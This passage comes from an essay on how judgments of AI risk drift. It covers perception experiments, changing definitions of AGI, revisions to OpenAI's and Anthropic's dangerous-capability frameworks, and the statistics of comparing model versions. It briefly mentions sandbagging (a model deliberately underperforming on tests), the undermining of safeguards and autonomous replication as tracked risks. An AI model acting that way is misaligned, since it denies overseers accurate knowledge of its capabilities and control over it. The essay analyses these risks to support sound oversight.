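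The reverse case, in which examples become more common, matters more for a growing risk. In another experiment, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent for some of the 22 students, and those students stopped calling some of the middle shades blue. If "dangerous" works the same way, people will stop calling milder cases dangerous as dangerous cases become common. But this was a single small experiment, and the ones with faces and research proposals only tested what happens when bad cases become rare.

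### A possible explanation, and a failed replication

One explanation comes from Allen Parducci's 1965 range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item partly by its place between the lowest and highest items they have met, and partly by its rank among all of them. Suppose both count equally, and take shade 45 of the 100, which is slightly on the purple side. It lies about 0.44 of the way along the range from purple to blue. When all shades are equally common, 44 per cent of the dots are more purple than this one, so its rank is also 0.44. Its overall score is therefore 0.44, and someone who says "blue" above 0.5 will say "not blue".

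When the blue half supplies only 6 per cent of the dots, the 44 shades below shade 45 make up about 83 per cent of all dots, so shade 45's rank rises to 0.83. Its place in the range has not changed. The average of the two is about 0.64, and the same person now calls the dot blue.

These weights are only an illustration, but *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two colour experiments that replicated the shift and found that range-frequency theory and a rival model could both predict its size and timing. It also reports that when 90 per cent of the shades came from one category, this changed which shades looked similar to people who were not naming colours. If so, context affects more than the choice of words, and matching probably showed no order effect partly because the samples were visible. Levari himself argued for Parducci's theory in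 *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022).

Results outside colour are less consistent. In a 2022 study with 419 participants, Devine and colleagues reported that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, ran the study again in 2024 with 201 participants. The effect went in the same direction but was much smaller, and chance could easily have produced it.

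Clearer Thinking mostly blames the failure to replicate on the design, which the replication copied from the original study. People's judgments were most likely to shift for five of the 61 body images, all in the "overweight" half. That half supplied only 6 per cent of the images (27 of 450) in the last nine of 16 blocks. If the computer chose evenly among the 30 overweight bodies, each woman saw images from that group of five only about four or five times in total across those blocks. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it leaves the original finding without independent support.

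### Feedback can reverse the shift

Airport screeners and radiologists have the opposite problem. When the things they are looking for become rare, they miss a larger share of them. In laboratory searches, the miss rate can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items.

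People are too willing to say "blue" when blue dots are rare, but too reluctant to say "gun" when guns are rare. The students who judged dots never learned whether an answer was right, whereas many search experiments tell participants after every item. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that with the same kind of simple categories, people widened the rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did.

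Someone who keeps answering "not blue" and gets no feedback can conclude either that blue dots are rare or that she is being too strict. If she suspects she is too strict, she will relax her standard. Feedback settles the question by showing her that "not blue" is nearly always correct. It also shows her that most of her remaining mistakes are false alarms, which she can reduce by saying "blue" less often.

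Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards "nothing there". The size of that shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, a common sign that journals have published striking results and not dull ones. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects also lacked usable data.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, used a more realistic task. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, to decide whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 per cent, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" if they were given feedback, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither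 group changed its standard significantly.

The novices also carried their standard over from one block of images to the next. On the researchers' scale, zero means no preference for either answer, and higher numbers mean greater reluctance to say "blast". Novices who began without feedback had a score of about 0.04. Those who had just finished a block with feedback, in which blast cells had become rare, averaged 0.89 in the next block, even though half of the cells were now blast cells. Without feedback, they did not adjust during that block.

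Jeremy Wolfe found a similar pattern with images of skin lesions in a large online study, *How one block of trials influences the next*. With feedback, people became more cautious about diagnosing rare lesions, while without it they shifted slightly the other way, though that shift could have been due to chance. Lyu and colleagues conclude that rare categories widen reliably for simple stimuli with no clear standard of correctness, such as colours, but less strongly and consistently elsewhere. "Safe enough" also lacks a clear standard of correctness, so in this respect it is more like "blue" than "gun".

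### From coloured dots to judgments of risk

These findings differ in what they imply for someone who reviews AI systems. The table extends them to a borderline case that could count as either safe or unsafe.

| What the reviewer has been seeing | Experimental result | Likely verdict on the borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in order, from safe towards unsafe | Enhanced contrast (Égré and colleagues) | "Unsafe", sooner than in random order |
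| Mixed cases, more and more of them unsafe, no feedback | Narrowing (Levari and colleagues) | "Safe" |
| Mixed cases, fewer and fewer of them unsafe, no feedback | Widening (Levari and colleagues) | "Unsafe" |
| Mixed cases, fewer and fewer of them unsafe, with feedback | Greater reluctance to report a target (Caruso and colleagues) | "Safe" |

People may judge each case against the ones they have recently seen, which would explain the first three rows. In an ordered series that starts from green, every earlier shade was greener than the present one, so a middle shade looks blue by comparison. In a mixed series where blue dots have become common, the same shade looks purple. If this explanation is right, the direction of drift depends on which cases a reviewer has recently seen. A reviewer who remembers a long run of harmless systems will be quick to object to a slightly worse one, while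 a reviewer who deals with serious incidents every week may approve it.

As AI systems become more capable, reviewers may see more cases that they would once have called dangerous. These cases are likely to be mixed with milder ones rather than arranged in order from safe to dangerous. That resembles the second row more than the first, and the second row predicts that the standard will slip. But the only direct support for that prediction here is one experiment with coloured dots, in which only some of the 22 students saw blue dots become more common.

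*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that feedback on every decision would be impossible in real security work, since nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. The same is true of most safety reviews. Reviewers do, however, see that nothing terrible has followed from most of their approvals. They could take this as confirmation and, like the people with feedback, become more reluctant to object, even though a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters.

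These results may not apply directly to safety reviews. The blood-cell task took the professionals about 40 minutes and the novices about an hour, and the dots and faces were on screen for only half a second each. A safety review can take weeks, with written criteria and colleagues who argue, which might hold a standard steady or give people better excuses for moving it. The participants also had little to gain from either answer, whereas a company that wants to release a product has a strong interest in the answer that allows the release. The ethics-board experiment comes closest to a safety review because it used written descriptions of possible harm, but the proposals averaged only 25 words and nobody was going to carry them out.

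AI models that judge other AI models might drift too. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) argues that AI models should show the same widening as people if psychologists are to treat them as theories of human thinking. A language model that scores a long list of cases in one conversation could compare each case with earlier ones. Scoring each case in a separate conversation prevents this, though the examples in the model's instructions could still influence it.

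In the matching task, participants who could see a green sample and a blue sample gave answers that did not depend on the order of the shades, whereas asking the students with the dots to be consistent did not stop their standard from moving. This suggests a simple precaution for reviewers, who could keep written descriptions of a few clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable past cases in front of them and compare each new case with those. Nobody has shown that this works as well for descriptions of AI systems as for patches of colour, and it will help less when a new system is dangerous in a way that none of the old cases were.

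An organisation can also check whether its standards have drifted by mixing old cases in with new ones without telling the reviewers. If they now approve something they rejected two years ago, and nothing relevant has changed, their standard has moved. The organisation can learn this without knowing where the line between safe and unsafe should be.

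## Do the definitions of AGI and dangerous capability move as systems improve?

An organisation can use old cases to check whether its reviewers have drifted from a written standard, but they help less if someone has rewritten the standard. In AI, people have repeatedly changed what they meant by "intelligent", "general" or "dangerous" when a machine met the old description or came close to it. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, while others look more like ways to avoid an unwelcome answer.

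### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a computer can do it. Pamela McCorduck described this habit among critics in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

The best-known version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler later wrote in his CV that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His wording is a claim about intelligence, not about the habits of a research field. Taken literally, it implies that a chess master's skill stopped counting as intelligence once a machine could beat her.

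In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess. Many people concluded that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

That conclusion was reasonable. People had treated chess as a proxy for general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it was a poor one. Suppose someone gives a new chess program a 10 per cent chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks that a general program would win at this level 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one only 1 per cent of the time. A win should then raise her estimate to about 91 per cent. But if she learns that narrow programs can win 60 per cent of the time, the same win should raise it only to about 14 per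 cent.

This reasoning needs independent evidence that the program is narrow. There was plenty of evidence that Deep Blue was narrow, since it couldn't even play draughts. Someone who rejects a test only because a machine has passed it is assuming that no machine is intelligent.

People who admire AI systems have the habit too. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes a video that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 coded for him from a single prompt. He judges it to be at the level of a human expert, "the sort of performance I would once have associated with AGI", but he now calls the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His change of mind is a little like that of the students who stopped calling the middle shades blue when blue dots became common, though he gives a reason for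 his.

### What counts as AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be, how much work counts as "most", and which humans the systems must outperform.

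Those gaps became a practical problem when a contract depended on the word "AGI". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

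The profit test was easier to check than the charter's definition, but it was a bad proxy for intelligence, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion and a general system given away for free could earn nothing. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The following April, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies.

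Other industries have learned to avoid such triggers. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose issuers moved from triggers like a government's declaration of an emergency to measurements like the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft went a step further by making the payments independent of the term "AGI". That works for two companies dividing revenue, which only need terms they both accept, but it would not help a regulator who worries about what the systems can do.

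In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they adapt the tests psychologists use on people, covering ten broad abilities such as mathematics, working memory, visual processing and long-term memory storage. A system's AGI score is the average of its ten results, and 100 per cent signifies AGI.

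*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing memories would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't learn from its earlier work. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call this system AGI either, because their definition requires 100 per cent, so the objection is mainly to reading 90 per cent as "nearly there". Requiring full marks in every ability is also a problem, because a well-educated deaf adult would presumably fall short too.

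*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the AI systems tested in 2025 do not meet the definition of AGI it examines, because their abilities were too uneven, with long-term memory among the weakest. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether an AI must act on its own initiative or may wait for someone to prompt it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses the "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues, which instead separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. "AGI", like "intelligent", is vague on both dimensions, and setting a required score for one does not settle the other.

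Public claims have mostly ignored these definitions. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, answered Huang with criteria that he and Miles Brundage had already proposed. They had said that success in at least eight of their ten very different tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

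By November the argument had extended to superintelligence, or intelligence far beyond that of humans. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Musk declared two days later that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

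LeCun and Mollick could agree about everything these systems can do and still disagree about whether they are AGI. Mollick's working definition of AGI is an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. He deliberately leaves out the physical world, which is where LeCun looks for counterexamples. Someone deciding whether to let an AI run a laboratory would find it more useful to know which tasks each of them has in mind than whose definition is correct.

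### ARC-AGI and the successive tests

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, separates its definition of AGI from its tests. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its tests measure what it calls the residual gap between current AI and that goal, and it makes new tests as AI improves.

ARC-AGI-1 consisted of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles more complex. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, and the best scored 24 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but in spring 2026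 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, though both were leading models.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9 per cent with a different version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other version uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the AGI claim. But human players also remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher score isn't obviously unfair. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

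ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its response differs from the AI effect, though it looks similar. Its reasons also do not depend on who passed. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has neither.

Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that the number of actions a player needs would still distinguish people from machines, but Astra's results refuted this. Using the second version of the software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But "efficiently" can also refer to cost. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

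A series like this can always postpone the answer, because its designers look for whatever machines still do badly. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes better versions of itself. The human standard for ARC-AGI-3 came from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Few of them could design a better AI model. If the next test compares machines with leading researchers, a low score will no longer show that machines lack something ordinary people have.

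### Changes to the dangerous-capability levels

Changing the definition of AGI mostly affects who can claim to have built it. The definition of a dangerous capability determines when a company must add safeguards, so changing it can affect the risks other people face.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from "low" to "critical". The 2025 version revised both the list and the levels.

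| What OpenAI changed in 2025 | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|
| Dropped the levels "low" and "medium" | They were "not operationally involved" in its work |
| Moved persuasion to other company policies | It does not fit the criteria for severe harm, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions |
| Split model autonomy, fully tracking only AI self-improvement | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests, and the accounts of how the other abilities cause harm are not mature enough |
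| Moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research list | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information |

OpenAI also broadened its focus in some areas. The research list includes sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, and the undermining of safeguards. The new edition also defines the two remaining levels in general terms. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "critical" ones create a new kind of risk "with no ready precedent".

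OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion from its tracked risks is consistent with its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI introduced the criteria for tracking a risk in the same edition, so anyone who doubts the removal will also ask why it chose those criteria. One criterion requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in public debate, like the one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, would probably not meet it for years, because people could still remedy the decline at each stage.

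The loss of "medium" is harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk, which suggests that the level was useful. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a High model goes on sale. A company could apply this rule just as strictly, but outsiders have fewer risk levels to help them tell whether it does.

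OpenAI made other parts of the framework more resistant to drift by tying them to fixed dates. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without the date, the threshold would become harder to reach every year, because each new model would have to improve on what older models already offered. For self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's researchers in 2024.

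OpenAI may still reduce its safeguards at a threshold if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. Fortune found that safety experts were divided over the revised policy, though some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

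A level can also move without any change to the official text. The 2025 edition describes a critical cyber model as one that can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ..." and do so "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) When OpenAI applied the level to Astra in *Path to Astra*, it left out the severity levels and wrote that the model works "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly easier to satisfy. This may just be plainer English, and a looser reading makes the safeguards apply sooner. But OpenAI could also read the level more strictly, which would delay them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests that decide such cases.

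Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in similar ways. Its October 2024 edition turned autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and survive without human help, from a threshold that triggered stricter safeguards into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic said it wanted to clarify which abilities would need more than its existing safeguards. Both companies gave autonomous replication a smaller role. They may have learned the same lesson about it, but they also share a commercial interest in having fewer thresholds to cross.

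OpenAI's latest proposal makes movement part of the rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

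perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is a good reason to combine it with other tests, as OpenAI suggests. Whoever sets the limit should also expect to revise it.

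### Telling the causes apart

Changes to these definitions have at least three possible causes. A test may have turned out to be a poor proxy for the capability it was meant to measure. The people, tools or rival systems used for comparison may have changed. Or the old threshold may have become inconvenient. The stated reason rarely shows which cause applies, because a company that finds a threshold inconvenient will usually call it a poor proxy, and may be right.

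Critics can show that a test is a poor proxy by finding a system that passes it but lacks the ability it was supposed to measure. Deep Blue did this for chess as a test of general intelligence. A dangerous-capability test would be misleading in the same way if a model answered every examination question about laboratory work but gave beginners no help in a real laboratory. The test could also miss a danger, if a model failed the examination but beginners still succeeded with its help. Both kinds of error are good evidence against a test, so a company that looks only for the kind that would let it relax a limit is using the evidence selectively.

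Applying the new definition to people and older systems can reveal a change of comparison class. If an ordinary adult met the old standard for general intelligence but fails the new one, someone has raised the standard for people, regardless of any change in the machines. The same check works for tools, by asking whether a model that would have counted as dangerous compared with the software of 2021 still does compared with today's.

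The timing and direction of revisions are the best evidence that a company changed a threshold because it was inconvenient. Internal drafts and test results could show whether the company began to rewrite the threshold before or after it learned that a model would cross it. It also matters whether the revisions always favour whoever makes them. If tightening and loosening were equally likely each time, five independent revisions would all loosen the rules only about 3 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because a company that started with very cautious rules could have honest reasons to loosen them repeatedly.

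In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was doing so after Astra had come close to the critical cyber threshold. The timing gave reason to suspect that OpenAI was moving the threshold for its own convenience, but whatever the rewrite eventually changes, OpenAI did not use it to keep Astra below the critical level. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, in an announcement that still linked to its April 2025 update.

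It is often right to revise these definitions. If researchers had kept chess as the test of general intelligence, they would have had to announce that machines had it in 1997. Companies wrote their first dangerous-capability levels before anyone had seen a model with those capabilities, so they were unlikely to get them all right. They also need to be able to revise their frameworks to add dangers, such as sandbagging, that people only later begin to take seriously. And if Raffman is right that a vague word has many permitted stopping places, moving a line from one to another is not a mistake.

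A series of small, permitted revisions can end in a definition that nobody would have accepted at the start. This risk is worse for dangerous capabilities than for AGI, because a threshold that is too high can leave people without a safeguard. A company should therefore need stronger evidence to raise a threshold than to lower it. It could also keep running the old test for a while after adopting a new one and publish both results. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, everyone could see what the revision had changed and judge the stated reason for it.

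## Can tests detect the difference between one model version and the next?

Publishing scores from both the old test and the new one helps only if the scores are precise enough to show a change. Developers often release a version only slightly better than the last, and the improvement can easily be smaller than the test's error. An accuracy score isn't vague in the way "acceptable" is, but a test can still have too few questions to distinguish 70 per cent from 71.

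### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model could answer 70 per cent of all the questions that a test's designers might have asked, and they choose 500 of them at random. The model should get about 350 right, but with a different 500 it might have got 338 or 361. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which in this case means within 4 points.

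When researchers compare two versions, both scores contain errors. If each version answers its own 500 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or about 2.9 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires a measured gap of 1.96 × 2.9, or about 5.7 points.

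The test would still miss a *true* gap of 5.7 points about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. The test will detect a gap four times in five, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, only if the true gap is at least about (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.9, or 8.1 points. This threshold is called the test's minimum detectable effect.

The same reasoning gives the number of questions each version must answer for researchers to detect a gap of size d:

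n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d².

Detecting an improvement from 70 to 71 per cent takes about 33,000 questions per version. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, d, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

### Ten gains that nobody notices

Suppose a model starts at 70 per cent and each of its ten successors improves by one point. Every version answers 500 new questions.

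| Version | True accuracy | Chance of a significant difference from the version before | Chance of a significant difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st successor | 71% | 6% | 6% |
| 3rd successor | 73% | 6% | 18% |
| 5th successor | 75% | 7% | 43% |
| 8th successor | 78% | 7% | 83% |
| 10th successor | 80% | 7% | 96% |

Comparing each version with the next is barely better than guessing. On average, fewer than one of the ten comparisons would be significant, and 5 per cent would be significant even if nothing had changed. For the first successor, about one in six significant results would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse. But the tenth successor is clearly different from the original. If the test measures a dangerous skill, a committee that approves each version because it is not significantly more dangerous than the last could easily approve all ten.

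Even if tests find no significant difference between each model version and the next, those results don't show whether the last version differs from the first. Similarly, neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's dial feel the same, but distant ones don't.

### Asking both versions the same questions

The simplest improvement is paired testing, in which both versions answer the same questions and researchers analyse the differences question by question. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some questions are hard for every model, and pairing ensures that neither version scores lower because it happened to draw more of them.

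Only the questions on which the versions disagree then affect the comparison. Suppose that out of 500 shared questions, the new version gets 40 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old one got right. It is ahead by 20 questions, or 4 points. The standard error is

√(40 + 20 − 20²/500)/500,

or about 1.5 points, so the gain is significant. With separate sets of questions, a 4-point gap would not have been. If two versions disagree on 12 per cent of questions, as these do, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 9,400 shared questions instead of 33,000 for each version. That is still far more than most tests contain.

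Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer differently each time. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The correlation he assumes between the two models' scores should give slightly lower figures, 12.9 and 6.8.) Unlimited repeats would reduce the minimum detectable effect by only about another point, because the choice of questions would still involve chance.

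*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) ran into a similar limit when it followed 27 independent attempts by models to improve their harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. With that many attempts, the experiment could reliably detect an average gain of about 6.4 points, but detecting a gain of 3 points would have taken about 124 attempts. On the paper's assumptions, testing each harness over and over would only have lowered the detectable gain to about 5.9 points.

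Miller also warns that questions often come in related groups. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error of one model's score, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions.

Counting wins across tests can mislead for the same reasons. In Miller's example, an invented model called Dreadnought beats another, Galleon, by about 3 points on each of two tests and loses a third by 2.5 points. Only the loss is statistically significant. The third test has 5,000 questions, while one of the other two has 164 and the other has 250 problems, each posed in ten languages.

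Later work applies these methods to public rankings. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines whether a model that scores 78.3 per cent is really better than one that scores 77.5. It proposes publishing a resolution ratio, which is the number of questions in a benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the gap. If the two models disagreed on 20 per cent of questions, detecting a 0.8-point gap would take about 24,500 questions. A benchmark with 12,032 questions, the size the paper considers, would have a ratio of about 0.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that many published comparisons cannot support the distinctions their tables imply, and advises developers to calculate a test's power before they pay for it.

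### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A test that is too small will usually find no significant difference, whether or not there is one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories drift between AI models, measured a difference of 0.009 between two conditions, but the study was too small to detect a difference below about 0.033. It therefore says that its result fits an effect too small for it to detect at least as well as it fits no effect. It estimates that it would need 10 to 15 times as much data to detect an effect of the size it measured.

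Small tests are a more serious problem for rare harms. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of dangerous prompts, and the next version halves that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that eight existing safety tests would have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. An 80 per cent chance would require about 4,670 prompts per version. The tests would be just as likely to miss a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, which matters more to anyone relying on them for a warning.

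The paper adds that a test too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put an upper limit on one model's harm rate. By the rule of 3/n for clean records, a model that answers all 400 prompts of the HarmBench test safely probably has a harm rate below about 0.75 per cent on prompts of that kind. A committee that only needs the rate to be below 1 per cent can use this result even if it doesn't know whether the new version is safer than the old one.

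An equivalence test is the right tool for showing that two versions are about equally good. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90 per cent interval, lies inside that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points. With a separate set of 500 questions for each version, the interval extends about 4.8 points on either side of the measured gap, so even identical scores would fail to show equivalence. If the versions were equally good, researchers would need about 9,000 questions for each to have a four-in-five chance of showing it.

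Equivalence testing reverses the incentive to use small tests. A company that runs an ordinary test with too few questions can usually report "no significant difference", but an equivalence test with too few questions is impossible to pass. However, the margin limits only the change from one version to the next, so ten versions could each be within 2 points of the last while the total change came to almost 20.

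*JudgeSense* (2026) shows why an estimate close to zero does not prove that an effect is unimportant. It measures how much the wording of instructions affects the consistency of AI models that grade other models' answers, and treats any effect smaller than 0.02 as unimportant. An earlier version of the work, which tested three graders from one company, reported no effect on a task about factual accuracy. With 24 graders, only four of the estimates for that task were within 0.02 of zero, and ten of the 24 came from tests too small to detect an effect of the size they reported. The paper also states that the threshold was set after the first grader's results came in. In an equivalence test, researchers should set the threshold before seeing any data, because otherwise they can choose one that fits the results.

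### Adding up the evidence over many versions

Testing each version separately wastes most of the information in a long series. Factories have an old way of catching slow drift in their products, called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". After each new version, reviewers take its score, subtract the score of a fixed baseline and a small allowance for noise, and add the result to a running total, which can never fall below zero:

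new total = max(0, old total + score − baseline − allowance).

They raise an alarm when the total passes a limit that they set beforehand.

Suppose the original model's true accuracy is known to be 70 per cent, each successor gains 1 point, the allowance is 1 point and the limit is 8. If each successor's score equalled its true accuracy, the totals after the first five would be 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, so the fifth would set off the alarm. If the model never changed, these settings would produce a false alarm less than once in 250 versions on average, compared with about once in 20 for a separate 5 per cent test of each version against the baseline. Reviewers need to measure the baseline carefully, because any error in it enters the total with every version, and they must keep it fixed. If they used the previous version as the baseline, the allowance would cancel each 1-point gain and the total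 would accumulate only noise.

Another option is to fit a straight line through all eleven scores. With 500 questions per version, the standard error of the average gain per version is about 0.2 points, so a steady gain of 1 point is about five standard errors above zero. This is strong evidence that the versions are improving, although nobody could show an improvement between any single pair of neighbouring versions.

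Measurements of progress are often more convincing as trends. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain, but it is hard to explain as noise. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

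### METR's overlapping intervals

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

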